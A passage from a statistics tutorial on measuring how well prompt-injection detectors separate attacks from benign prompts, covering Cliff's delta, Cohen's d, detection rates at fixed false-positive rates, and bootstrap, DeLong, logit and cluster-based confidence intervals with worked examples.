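The mistake makes the labels for delta slightly stricter than Cohen's own. That does little harm in itself, but the idea behind it leads to wrong readings of delta. Meissel and Yao compare the scores 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 with the scores 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, correctly obtain a delta of 0.40, and interpret it as 40% non-overlap. Comparing the share of each group at each score shows that the two distributions overlap by 70%, so the non-overlap is 30% of each distribution, or 46% of their combined area if measured as $U_1$.

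They also say that a delta of 0 indicates complete overlap. The earlier example, in which attacks score at both extremes and benign prompts score in the middle, is a counterexample because delta is 0 even though the distributions do not overlap.

The conversion from delta to Cohen's $d$ also distorts comparisons. In Meissel and Yao's data on two schools, where teachers rated pupils on a four-point scale, delta is 0.12. They convert this to a $d$ of 0.16, compute a $d$ of 0.31 from the raw ratings, and conclude that the raw figure is an overestimate. The normal-model formula converts the same delta to a $d$ of about 0.21, so their conversion accounts for roughly a third of the gap between 0.16 and 0.31. The normal-model formula is also only a rough guide, because it assumes continuous scores and a third of the pairs are ties.

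Even if the conversion were correct, the labels would still rest on Cohen's original choices. Walker quotes Cohen's admission that these had "no more reliable a basis than my own intuition" and that he had invited readers not to use them if possible. The cut-offs also don't match Cliff's own usage. Feng and Cliff used deltas from 0.3 to 0.8 in their simulations and described that range as low to high. Under the labels, 0.3 falls just short of "medium" and 0.8 is far above the cut-off for "large".

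### How many attacks a "large" effect catches

In a psychology experiment, a shift of 0.8 standard deviations in a group's average can be an impressive result. A detector has to decide about each prompt separately, and most of the prompts it sees are harmless. The normal model shows what a given AUC would mean for that task. To hold the FPR at 1%, the threshold must be 2.326 standard deviations above the benign mean, since 1% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. The attack mean is $d$ standard deviations above the benign mean, so the share of attacks over the threshold is

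$$\text{TPR at 1\% FPR} = \Phi(d - 2.326).$$

Replacing 2.326 with 1.645 gives the TPR at an FPR of 5%.

| AUC | Delta | Cohen's $d$ | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.737 | 0.474 | 0.90 | 8% | 23% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.81 | 30% | 57% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 2.33 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 3.29 | 83% | 95% |

Suppose a detector receives 100 attacks and 10,000 benign prompts. If its delta is just high enough to be labeled "large", it would catch about eight attacks at a 1% FPR and raise 100 false alarms. "Large" is therefore a weak standard for a detector. All four rows of the table are labeled "large", although the share of attacks caught at a 1% FPR rises about tenfold from the first row to the last.

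Published detector results show the same problem with the label. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) tested whether a text classifier's confidence can reveal that a prompt injection has hijacked it. For each of five systems, the study chose a score and its direction on one half of the data and measured AUC on the other. The AUCs were 0.55, 0.84, 0.86, 0.88 and 0.94, which correspond to deltas of 0.10, 0.68, 0.72, 0.76 and 0.88. Four of the five deltas are "large", but under the normal model those four scores would catch between 18% and 45% of hijacks at a 1% FPR.

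The normal model sometimes fits well. Lin, Rabinovich and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Perceptually-Motivated Assessment of Photographic Consistency in Paired Clinical Photographs*, scored 134 matched pairs of surgical photographs and 134 mismatched ones. The standardised difference between the means was 2.15, for which the formula predicts an AUC of 0.936, and they measured an AUC of 0.928. The table also applies to scores that are not normal if some increasing transformation, such as taking log-odds, would make both classes normal with equal spread, because AUC and the TPR at a fixed FPR depend only on the order of the scores.

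The assumption of equal spread matters much more at a low FPR than it does for AUC. At a 1% FPR, a detector with an AUC of 0.90 catches 61% of attacks if attack scores have twice the standard deviation of benign scores, but only 4% if they have half. The table's 30% is a useful benchmark for what an AUC of 0.90 might mean, but an evaluator who has the scores should measure the TPR directly.

### Delta and Cohen's d on awkward scores

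Cohen's $d$ can also be computed for detector scores, and it agrees with delta when both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal variances. For the nine prompts, $d$ is 1.26, from which the normal model predicts an AUC of 0.81, close to the actual 0.825. Li (2015) points out that the accuracy of $d$ depends on these two conditions, and detector scores often meet neither.

Scores without an upper limit, such as perplexity, tend to be skewed, so a few extreme prompts can dominate the mean and standard deviation. Suppose the highest attack score in the example were 9.0 instead of 0.90. Cohen's $d$ would fall from 1.26 to 0.83 even though that attack would be much further from the benign prompts, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation more than it raises the mean. Cliff's delta would remain 0.65. Taking logarithms would change $d$ again, so a reported $d$ is hard to interpret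 unless the reader knows the scale of the score.

Using delta on such data sacrifices little statistical power. Feng and Cliff compared a test based on delta with Welch's t-test, which compares means without assuming equal variances. They drew 2,000 pairs of samples in each of many settings, including skewed distributions and distributions with limits at one or both ends. With an adjusted confidence interval, the delta test falsely rejected the null hypothesis no more than 5% of the time in every setting. Welch's test exceeded 6% in several settings with unequal group sizes. Welch's test had slightly more power in small samples, but the two were similar once both groups had 30 members, and detector test sets are usually much larger.

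Both statistics work less well on saturated scores, which pile up near 0 and 1. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three prompt-injection detectors and found that their confidence about the attacks they missed stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 on every dataset, where 1 is complete certainty. The detectors missed between 53% and 84% of attacks even on data similar to those used to build them.

Suppose an invented detector of this kind gives 40% of attacks a score of 0.999, the other 60% a score of 0.002, and every benign prompt 0.001. Every attack outscores every benign prompt, so delta is 1. If the missed attacks scored 0.0005 instead, delta would be 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. Cohen's $d$ is about 1.2 in both cases. At any ordinary threshold, both versions catch 40% of attacks with no false alarms, so here $d$ is closer than delta to what an operator would see.

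Saving the scores to two decimal places would turn the missed attacks into ties and give a delta of 0.40 for both versions. The same detector could therefore have a "large", "medium" or negative delta depending on differences in the third or fourth decimal place. Saving log-odds at full precision prevents accidental ties, and a histogram of the scores shows whether delta depends on these small differences.

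Delta also has a ceiling of 1, which it reaches once every attack prompt outscores every benign one. It stays at 1 whether the gap between the classes is 0.001 or 0.5, while Cohen's $d$ continues to rise as the gap widens. A wide gap may leave more room for scores to drift before the classes overlap, so the lowest attack score and the highest benign score are also worth reporting for a detector with perfect separation.

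## Bootstrap confidence intervals for AUC and Cliff's delta

The AUC measured on a test set is an estimate of the true AUC, which is the value that an unlimited supply of prompts from the same sources would give. Another sample of prompts from those sources would give a slightly different estimate. A method for 95% confidence intervals should produce a range that contains the true AUC for 95% of such samples. The interval accounts for chance in which prompts the evaluator collected, but not for differences between the test set and deployment traffic.

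The bootstrap imitates the repeated draws with the prompts already in hand:

1. Draw $m$ scores at random from the $m$ attack scores, with replacement, so that some scores appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw $n$ scores from the $n$ benign scores in the same way.
3. Compute the AUC of this resample.
4. Repeat 2,000 to 10,000 times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting AUCs as the limits of the interval.

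In the nine-prompt example, the attacks score 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, the benign prompts score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60, and the AUC is 0.825. One possible resample has attack scores of 0.30, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.90 and benign scores of 0.10, 0.30, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.60. Each copy of the attack at 0.30 scores above one benign prompt and ties with another, which counts as 1.5. The other two attacks score above all five benign prompts, so each counts as 5. The resample's AUC is (1.5 + 1.5 + 5 + 5)/20 = 0.65.

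This example is small enough to compute the bootstrap exactly, since there are only 4⁴ × 5⁵ = 800,000 equally likely resamples. About 2.4% of them have an AUC of 0.475 or less and about 3.6% have an AUC of 0.50 or less, so the 2.5th percentile is 0.50. About 15% have an AUC of 1, so the 97.5th percentile is 1.00. An interval from 0.50 to 1.00 is nearly useless, but it fairly reflects how little nine prompts can establish.

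Cliff's delta does not need a separate bootstrap because its interval can be computed by rescaling the AUC interval. Here the delta interval is 0.00 to 1.00. It is twice as wide as the AUC interval only because delta ranges from −1 to 1, while AUC ranges from 0 to 1.

With larger test sets, software draws a random selection of resamples, which adds some noise to the interval's limits. With 2,000 resamples, the reported 2.5th percentile will usually fall between percentiles 1.8 and 3.2 of the full bootstrap distribution, and with 10,000, between 2.2 and 2.8. Using more resamples reduces this noise but not the uncertainty that comes from having too few prompts.

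Some programs resample all the prompts together instead of keeping the classes separate. The numbers of attack and benign prompts then vary, and a resample may contain only one class, which leaves its AUC undefined. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, resampled this way to compare confidence scores for answers to multiple-choice questions and discarded any one-class resamples. With nine prompts, about 0.6% of resamples would contain only one class, but with 50 prompts in each class, practically none would. Resampling each class separately better matches a test set whose builder fixed the number of prompts in each class.

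Both versions assume that the prompts are independent. Prompts that share a template or conversation break this assumption, which can make the intervals very unreliable. In simulations with strong correlation between repeated tests on the same subject, *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* found that the ordinary bootstrap's 95% interval contained the true AUC only 63% to 82% of the time.

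### Standard errors without resampling

Formulas for the standard error of AUC are useful for checking a bootstrap. DeLong's method, from 1988, gives $\sqrt{S_A^2/m + S_B^2/n}$, where $S_A^2$ and $S_B^2$ are the variances of the attack shares and the benign shares. This is also the denominator of the Brunner–Munzel statistic. In the running example it is $\sqrt{0.056/4 + 0.044/5} = 0.151$. The usual normal interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 0.53 to 1.12, and its upper limit is impossible because AUC cannot exceed 1.

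Hanley and McNeil's formula needs only the AUC, written $A$ below, and the number of prompts in each class:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{mn}}.$$

$Q_1$ is the chance that two random attacks both outscore the same benign prompt, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one attack outscores two random benign prompts. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as $A/(2-A)$ and $2A^2/(1+A)$, which are exact if the scores in both classes follow exponential distributions. With these approximations, a reader can compute a confidence interval for a published AUC without the scores.

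For an AUC of 0.85 from 50 attack prompts and 50 benign ones, $Q_1$ is 0.739, $Q_2$ is 0.781 and $A^2$ is 0.7225. The three terms in the numerator are 0.128, 0.815 and 2.870, which sum to 3.813. Dividing by 2,500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.039, so the interval runs from about 0.77 to 0.93. Under the normal model with equal spread, a score with an AUC near the bottom of that range would catch about one attack in ten at a 1% FPR, and one near the top would catch about four in ten.

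Hanley and McNeil's formula can agree very closely with the bootstrap. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) tested five ways of detecting prompt injections from a model's internal state. One of them, Attention Tracker, measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the trusted instruction. On Qwen, it separated 800 successful injections from 1,000 benign prompts with an AUC of 0.949. The margin from 2,000 bootstrap resamples was ±0.011, and the formula gives the same margin.

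The formula also shows which prompts are worth collecting. If benign prompts are plentiful, the standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{A^2(1-A)}{(1+A)\,m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of attacks. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* applies this to a search for active drug molecules among many inactive ones. An AUC of 0.9 with ten active molecules has a standard error of 0.065, and adding more inactive molecules would hardly reduce it. In the same way, an evaluator with ten examples of a new attack family can't get a precise AUC by adding another 10,000 benign prompts.

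The approximation for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ is the weak point. Blume (2009), in *Bounding Sample Size Projections for the Area Under a ROC Curve*, points out that planned sample sizes are very sensitive to assumptions about the variance of AUC, which depends on two correlations that are hard to estimate before a study. He derives bounds on the sample size that do not require these correlations. The standard error is at most $\sqrt{A(1-A)/k}$, where $k$ is the size of the smaller class. For an AUC of 0.85 with 50 prompts per class, this bound is 0.050, so the estimate of 0.039 could be too low by at most about a quarter.

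A paper may not report a standard error for its AUC or enough data to compute DeLong's. In *Confidence Intervals for the Area under the ROC Curve*, Cortes and Mohri derive intervals from a classifier's error rate and the number of prompts in each class, without assuming anything about the score distribution. Their method is useful to a reader who has only a summary table, but an evaluator who has the scores can compute an interval directly from them.

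### Keeping the limits below 1

A normal interval can run past 1 because it is symmetric, while the uncertainty in a high AUC is not. An estimate of 0.95 can be too high by a lot but too low by at most 0.05. One remedy is to compute the interval on the logit scale, which has no upper limit, and convert it back. The transformed estimate and its standard error are

$$L = \ln\frac{A}{1-A}, \qquad \text{SE}_L = \frac{\text{SE}}{A(1-A)}.$$

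In the running example, $L$ is 1.55 and its standard error is 1.04, so the limits are −0.50 and 3.60. Converting them back with $A = 1/(1+e^{-L})$ gives 0.38 and 0.97. In the drug-search example, two standard errors either side of 0.9 give 0.77 and 1.03, though an AUC can't exceed 1. The logit method gives 0.68 and 0.97. It also moves the lower limit down, by 0.09 in this example and by 0.15 in the running example, so cutting off a normal interval at 1 would correct only the upper limit.

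The bootstrap has its own correction for lopsided distributions, the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval. Instead of always taking the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, it takes the percentiles

$$\Phi\!\left(z_0 + \frac{z_0 \pm 1.96}{1 - a\,(z_0 \pm 1.96)}\right).$$

The bias correction $z_0$ is the standard normal quantile of the share of resampled AUCs below the original AUC. If half are below it, $z_0$ is zero. The acceleration $a$ measures how skewed the influence of individual prompts on the AUC is. Software estimates it by leaving out one prompt at a time. If $z_0$ and $a$ are both zero, the formula returns the ordinary percentile interval.

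In the running example, about 43% of resamples fall below 0.825, counting ties as half, so $z_0$ is −0.17. The acceleration is −0.04, because the attack at 0.30 and the benign prompt at 0.60 lower the AUC much more than any prompt raises it. The formula then gives roughly the 0.6th and 93rd percentiles, which are 0.35 and 1.00. Only about 12 of 2,000 resamples would lie below the 0.6th percentile, so BCa intervals need the larger numbers of resamples.

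| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| BCa bootstrap | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Hanley–McNeil, normal | 0.52 | 1.13 |
| DeLong, normal | 0.53 | 1.12 |
| DeLong, logit scale | 0.38 | 0.97 |

The lower limits range from 0.35 to 0.53 for the same nine prompts. The methods give more similar limits when there is more data. *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)* computes nine kinds of interval for one diagnostic data set with an AUC of about 0.86. The lower limits range from 0.787 to 0.802 and the upper limits from 0.909 to 0.936, so an evaluator could choose any of these intervals without changing the practical conclusion.

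### How often the intervals contain the true value

Researchers test an interval method by simulating thousands of data sets from distributions with a known AUC and measuring the share of intervals that contain it, called the method's coverage. A 95% interval with 88% coverage misses the true AUC 12% of the time instead of 5%.

Symmetric intervals do badly when the AUC is high and there are few prompts, which is often the case for detector results. *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)* reports that, in simulations with a sample size of 40 and a true AUC of 0.9, coverage was 88% for an interval based on Bamber's variance formula, 89% for one based on the Mann–Whitney statistic and 90% for one that assumes normal scores. These three methods reached about 95% only with a sample of 200 and a true AUC of 0.7. The logit interval had coverage of 95% to 96% in small samples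 and about 95% in samples of 100 or 200, whatever the true AUC.

The same simulations also tested several intervals designed for a simple proportion. The Wilson interval's coverage was nearly 95% at an AUC of 0.9 but fell to 92% at lower AUCs. The Clopper–Pearson interval's coverage was slightly too low at an AUC of 0.7 and as high as 98% at higher AUCs. Neither interval's coverage was as consistent as the logit method's.

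*Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) supports the same choice. Its intervals combined DeLong's standard error with the logit scale, and their coverage stayed close to 95% with as few as 63 cases in total, or 56 in a design with two samples. The paper's planning rule is easy to apply to detectors. If the true AUC is 0.9, a test set of 206 cases and 206 controls should have an 80% chance of producing a lower limit above 0.85, and 83% of 10,000 simulated studies did so.

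BCa bootstrap intervals appear to have better coverage than percentile intervals. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) compared the two for a version of AUC that pools the decisions for several classes, and BCa had significantly higher coverage at all nine sample sizes tested. A significance test doesn't measure how large the advantage is, so this is a reason to prefer BCa but not to distrust every published percentile interval.

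When all benign prompts have the same score, AUC is the proportion of attacks above that score, with ties counting half. Results for simple proportions therefore give an idea of when the percentile bootstrap is unreliable for AUC. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that its coverage was erratic and routinely below 95% for proportions of 0.8 or more with fewer than 50 observations. BCa was reliable with more than 50 observations and proportions below 0.9.

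The same paper tested adding pseudo-counts, which are artificial observations that keep the estimate away from its limits. One setting gave acceptable coverage at every sample size and proportion tested. Doubling that setting sometimes reduced coverage to 25% for proportions of 0.9 and 0.95 with fewer than 50 observations. Because the correction can work well at one strength and fail badly at another, it needs new simulations before it is used for AUC.

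For a detector with an AUC of 0.9 and 40 prompts, the evidence best supports the logit interval with DeLong's standard error. With several hundred prompts in each class and an AUC that isn't very close to 1, any of these methods is adequate.

### Perfect and nearly perfect separation

Suppose every attack prompt in a test set scores higher than every benign prompt. Every bootstrap resample then also separates the two classes perfectly, so AUC and Cliff's delta are 1 in every resample and both percentile intervals are [1, 1]. This happens whether each class has three prompts or 3,000.

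None of the other methods helps. DeLong's standard error and Hanley and McNeil's are both zero, and the logit of 1 is infinite. BCa fails because all of the resampled AUCs equal the original, so there is no spread to correct.

A valid lower bound is still easy to find. Match each attack with a different benign prompt, leaving any extra prompts unmatched, to form $n$ pairs that have no prompts in common. The pairs are independent, and the attack wins each one with a probability no higher than the true AUC. The chance that it wins all $n$ is therefore at most $\text{AUC}^n$. If that chance were below 5%, perfect separation would have been a surprising result. The AUC values that survive this test satisfy

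$$\text{AUC} \ge 0.05^{1/n},$$

which is a one-sided 95% confidence bound. It doesn't matter how the evaluator chooses the pairs, because the attack wins all of them under any matching.

| Prompts in the smaller class | Lower bound for AUC | Lower bound for delta |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.741 | 0.482 |
| 20 | 0.861 | 0.722 |
| 50 | 0.942 | 0.884 |
| 100 | 0.970 | 0.941 |
| 300 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.994 |

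A perfect result on 20 attacks and 20 benign prompts is therefore compatible with a true AUC of 0.87. With more than about 30 pairs, the bound is close to $1 - 3/n$.

No method can improve on this bound without further assumptions, even though 20 prompts in each class make 400 pairs and the bound uses only 20. Suppose the detector completely misses one kind of attack, which makes up 13% of all attacks and scores below every benign prompt, while all other attacks score above every benign prompt. The true AUC is then 0.87. A sample of 20 attacks will contain none of the missed kind with probability $0.87^{20}$, or about 6%, and the test set will then show perfect separation however many benign prompts it has. This is a realistic risk because detectors do sometimes miss whole kinds of attack.

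Bootstrap intervals are also too optimistic when the observed AUC is just below 1. Suppose a sample has 50 attacks and 50 benign prompts, and one attack scores below every benign prompt while the other 49 score above all of them. The AUC is 0.98. About 36% of resamples leave out the missed attack and have an AUC of 1, and very few contain it more than three times, so the percentile interval is 0.94 to 1.00. If every attack scores either above all benign prompts or below all of them, the true AUC is one minus the share of attacks missed, and an exact binomial interval for one miss in 50 puts its lower limit at 0.89. The bootstrap's lower limit is higher because it resamples from data with a 2% miss rate and doesn't account for the possibility that misses are common and the sample happened to contain only one.

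Shire and Kim compute bootstrap intervals from 10,000 resamples for their other main metrics but not for AUC, because their two fine-tuned detectors have AUCs of about 0.998, where they consider the bootstrap unreliable. They use the variation between five training runs instead. Unlike a bootstrap interval, this variation measures how much the AUC changes when they retrain a detector with a different random seed and test it on the same prompts.

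An interval might still have been informative. The test split has 2,070 injections and 1,848 benign prompts, and an AUC of 0.998 could arise from about four attacks that score below every benign prompt. Then the lower limit would be near 0.996 with the percentile bootstrap and near 0.995 with an exact method. The bootstrap interval would be too narrow, but the difference would hardly matter. When the AUC is close to 1, it helps to report how many prompts account for the pairs in which an attack scores below a benign prompt, because this number limits precision more than the total number of prompts does.

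### Intervals that exclude 0.5

If a 95% interval for AUC lies wholly above 0.5, the data are good evidence that the score ranks attacks above benign prompts more often than the reverse. This conclusion applies to prompts from the same sources as the test set. Whether the separation is large enough to use depends on how far above 0.5 the interval lies.

In a small sample, whether the AUC differs significantly from 0.5 may depend on the method. For the nine prompts, DeLong's normal interval starts at 0.53 and excludes 0.5. The logit interval starts at 0.38 and includes it, and the percentile bootstrap interval starts at 0.50. The exact Mann–Whitney p-value is 0.13. An analyst who tried all four and reported only the normal interval would be reporting a significant result from the method with the worst record in small samples.

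An interval that includes 0.5 can leave open whether a score is useful, or it can nearly rule that out. The running example's interval reaches from 0.50 to 1.00, so the score might be worthless or perfect. Gupta and Tembey report a much more informative interval for J-Lens, one of their methods, which reads off the concepts a model could put into words before it answers. On the model Gemma, J-Lens's AUC for successful injections was 0.519 ± 0.032, or roughly 0.49 to 0.55. That result comes close to ruling out any useful separation for those attacks, at least for the version of the method they tested.

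A permutation test checks whether the AUC differs from 0.5 more directly than a bootstrap interval does. It keeps the scores fixed, shuffles the "attack" and "benign" labels among the prompts many times, and recomputes the AUC after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffled AUCs at least as far from 0.5 as the real one. Analysts normally add one to both the numerator and denominator of that share so that the p-value can't be zero. With 10,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001.

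Bootstrap resamples keep each score with its own label, so their AUCs cluster around the observed AUC, which is 0.825 in the example. The permutation test shuffles the labels, which destroys any connection between score and label, so its AUCs cluster around 0.5. In the same example, the standard error is about 0.14 for the bootstrap and about 0.20 for the permutation test.

The bootstrap gives a range of plausible values for the AUC, while a basic permutation test gives only a p-value. But that p-value is exact even for small samples if the prompts are independent, and it still works under perfect separation, where the bootstrap returns [1, 1]. The permutation test has the same strict null hypothesis as the Mann–Whitney test, so a small p-value can partly reflect a difference in spread.

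### Comparing two scores on the same prompts

If a new detector and an old one have scored the same prompts, evaluators should use a paired bootstrap to test whether the new one separates attacks better. The program resamples the prompts, keeping both detectors' scores for each prompt drawn. On each resample, it computes both AUCs and subtracts the old detector's from the new one's. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these differences are the endpoints of the 95% confidence interval.

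The pairing matters because a prompt that is hard for one detector is often hard for the other. A resample with many hard prompts lowers both AUCs, and the subtraction removes much of this shared luck. If $r$ is the correlation between the two estimated AUCs, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2}.$$

Suppose two detectors have AUCs of 0.85 and 0.90 on 50 attacks and 50 benign prompts. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives standard errors of 0.039 and 0.032, so the separate intervals are 0.77 to 0.93 and 0.84 to 0.96. Although these intervals overlap, the data may still distinguish the detectors if both scored the same prompts. If each scored its own set, the interval for the difference would run from −0.05 to 0.15, which includes zero. If they scored the same prompts and $r$ is 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls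 to 0.023 and the interval runs from 0.004 to 0.096, so the second detector is better, though possibly by very little.

Overlapping confidence intervals are poor evidence that two AUCs don't differ, even without pairing. When two independent AUCs have the same standard error, their 95% intervals overlap until the AUCs are 3.9 standard errors apart, but a gap of 2.8 standard errors is enough for a significant difference. If two ordinary normal intervals don't overlap, the interval for the difference excludes zero, because its margin of error is never larger than the sum of the two separate margins.

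In Gupta and Tembey's results on Gemma, a method based on how closely injected text resembles a system instruction had an AUC of 0.802 ± 0.023 for successful injections and 0.757 ± 0.020 for unsuccessful ones. The lower end of the first interval (0.779) is just above the upper end of the second (0.777), but the interval for the difference, 0.046 ± 0.023, is well above zero. The comparison is only half paired because the two groups contain different attack prompts but share the same 1,000 benign prompts. In each resample, Gupta and Tembey used the same draw of benign prompts for both AUCs, which preserves the sampling variation the AUCs share.

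*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* uses a fully paired bootstrap to compare two methods that rate whether a jailbreak succeeded. On one dataset, the new method's AUC was 34.8 percentage points higher than its strongest rival's, with an interval from 29.5 to 40.0. On another, where the paper claims only that the two are comparable, the new method's AUC was 1.2 points lower, with an interval from −3.4 to 0.8. This result doesn't show that the methods are equal, because the interval includes deficits of more than three points. The paper computes each p-value from the same resamples, as twice the share of differences that fall on the less common side of zero.

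Running many comparisons makes it likely that some intervals will exclude zero by chance. Phalod reports 20 paired intervals, covering five language models, two question sets and two wordings of a prompt that asks the model to check its own answer. For one model, the self-check raised AUC from 0.593 to 0.667, with an interval for the gain from 0.020 to 0.129. For another, AUC rose from 0.590 to 0.624, but the interval included zero. If self-checking made no difference anywhere, about one interval in 20 would still exclude zero, so Phalod describes the uncorrected intervals as exploratory. The largest gains, however, are above 0.3 with lower limits near 0.28, which is far too large to be due to chance.

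A bootstrap over prompts also treats each detector as fixed, so it leaves out variation between training runs, which matters when the claim is about a training method. Shire and Kim added harmless examples with attack-like wording to the training data of a DistilBERT detector. On hard benign prompts from public sources, the mean FPR over five training runs fell by 0.071, and the bootstrap interval over prompts for this change (−0.084 to −0.058) excluded zero. A paired t-test across the five runs gave a p-value of 0.13, because the size of the change varied so much between runs. Shire and Kim consider the t-test more suitable and call the improvement suggestive. A rank test on five runs could not have reached significance at the 0.05 level, because five pairs have only 32 possible patterns of signs and the lowest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625.

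## Intervals when prompts share an origin

The intervals described so far treat every prompt as an independent draw, but attack sets are rarely built that way. An evaluator may fill each of five jailbreak templates (fixed wordings with a slot for a request) with twenty requests, rewrite one base request in many ways, or take several prompts from one conversation. Prompts with a common origin form a cluster, and a detector tends to score them alike. If it recognises a template's wording, it will probably catch most of the twenty attacks that use it; if not, it will probably miss most of them. After nineteen attacks from one template, a twentieth therefore adds little information.

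A prompt-level bootstrap gives too narrow an interval for such data. Each resample of 100 attacks contains roughly twenty from each of these five templates, so every resample has nearly the same mix of easy and hard templates. An evaluator who collected five different templates could get a very different mix, and the interval doesn't account for that variation.

### What clustering costs

AUC is the mean, over the $m$ attacks, of $V_i$, the share of benign prompts that attack $i$ outscores. Suppose the benign set is so large that chance in its selection hardly matters. If the attacks are independent and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $V_i$, the variance of AUC is $\sigma^2/m$. If they come in clusters of $c$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the shares of two attacks in the same cluster, each attack also has a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$ with $c-1$ others. The variance becomes

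$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (c-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits to Kish's work on survey sampling. For 100 attacks, 20 from each of five templates, with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 100 attacks therefore carry as much information as 100/10.5, or about 10, independent attacks.

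| Attacks | Templates | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 | Effective number, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 91 | 67 |
| 100 | 20 | 71 | 33 |
| 100 | 5 | 34 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 48 | 9.95 |

Filling the same five templates with ten times as many requests barely raises the effective number of attacks when the correlation is 0.5, because that number can never exceed 5/0.5 = 10. Unequal clusters lower it further. If one template supplies 80 of the 100 attacks and the other four supply five each, the design effect is 33 and the effective number is three.

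Suppose the AUC is 0.85 on 100 attacks and 1,000 independent benign prompts. If the attacks are also independent, Hanley and McNeil's approximations give a standard error of 0.025 and a 95% interval of 0.80 to 0.90. If the attacks instead come from five templates, with a correlation of 0.5 between attacks from the same template, the standard error is 0.079 and the interval runs from 0.70 to 1. Intervals calculated without accounting for the templates would contain the true AUC less than half the time.

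A correlation of 0.5 is high but plausible. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors with and without clustering on ordinary language-model tests. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.5 if the passages have similar numbers of questions. On MGSM, which presents each of 250 maths problems in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, implying a correlation of about 0.3. An attack set translated into several languages has the same structure. On RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, the ratio was only 1.10.

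The design effect also predicts simulation results fairly well. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* simulated 100 subjects with six test results each, where every subject was either always positive or always negative. With a correlation of 0.45 between a subject's results, the formula predicts about 72% coverage for an ordinary 95% interval, and the ordinary bootstrap had 74% to 75%. With a correlation of 0.98, the formula predicts 58%, and the ordinary bootstrap had 55% to 57%. A bootstrap that resampled whole subjects had about 94% coverage in both cases.

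### Resampling whole clusters

The cluster bootstrap repeats the step that created the dependence, which is the choice of templates, requests or conversations:

1. Give every prompt a cluster label. A prompt with no relatives is a cluster of one.
2. Draw as many clusters as the test set contains, with replacement.
3. Keep every prompt of each cluster drawn. If a cluster comes up twice, include all its prompts twice.
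4. Compute the AUC, repeat and take percentiles as in the ordinary bootstrap.

Suppose attacks come from five equally large templates, and the attacks from each template outscore, on average, 99%, 97%, 95%, 84% and 50% of a very large benign set. The AUC is the mean of these, 0.85. Resampling the templates with replacement gives only 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely draws, and the 95% percentile interval of their AUCs is 0.67 to 0.97.

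Attack and benign prompts are often clustered differently, such as by template for attacks and by user conversation for benign prompts. If no cluster contains both classes, the program draws attack clusters and benign clusters separately, keeping the original number of each. If some clusters contain both, as when a base request appears in a plain version and an attack version, the program has to draw those clusters whole, because splitting them by class would discard the connection between the two versions.

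That connection can narrow the interval. Obuchowski (1997), in *Nonparametric analysis of clustered ROC curve data*, extended DeLong's method to clusters of any composition. Let $W_j$ be the share of attacks that outscore benign prompt $j$, and write $A$ for the AUC. Apart from small-sample corrections, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_g \Bigl(\sum_{i \in g}\frac{V_i - A}{m} + \sum_{j \in g}\frac{W_j - A}{n}\Bigr)^2},$$

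where $g$ runs over the clusters. If a base request raises the scores of both its versions, the attack version outscores more benign prompts than usual, and fewer attacks than usual outscore the benign version. The two inner sums then have opposite signs and partly cancel.

Bay, Glynn and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data*, simulated an extreme case in which positive and negative labels were assigned at random within clusters. DeLong's ordinary interval had about 94% coverage even though scores within a cluster were strongly correlated. Clustering reduces coverage most when each cluster contains only one class, as is usual for attack templates.

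*ROC analysis of clustered data with R*, a guide to Obuchowski's method, uses 65 arteries from 36 patients as an example. One reader's AUC was 0.984 with a standard error of 0.011, and the normal interval had an upper limit of 1.005. The logit scale keeps the limits below 1 here too, and gives an interval of about 0.94 to 0.996.

Prompts can also belong to two clusters at once, for instance if an evaluator inserts the same 50 requests into each of 20 templates. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) used 116 survey questions answered for up to 2,700 fictional people, and clustered its standard errors by both question and person. For AUC, an analyst can add the squared standard errors clustered by template and by request, then subtract the squared standard error that treats each combination of template and request as its own cluster, to remove what the first two both include.

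### When there are few clusters

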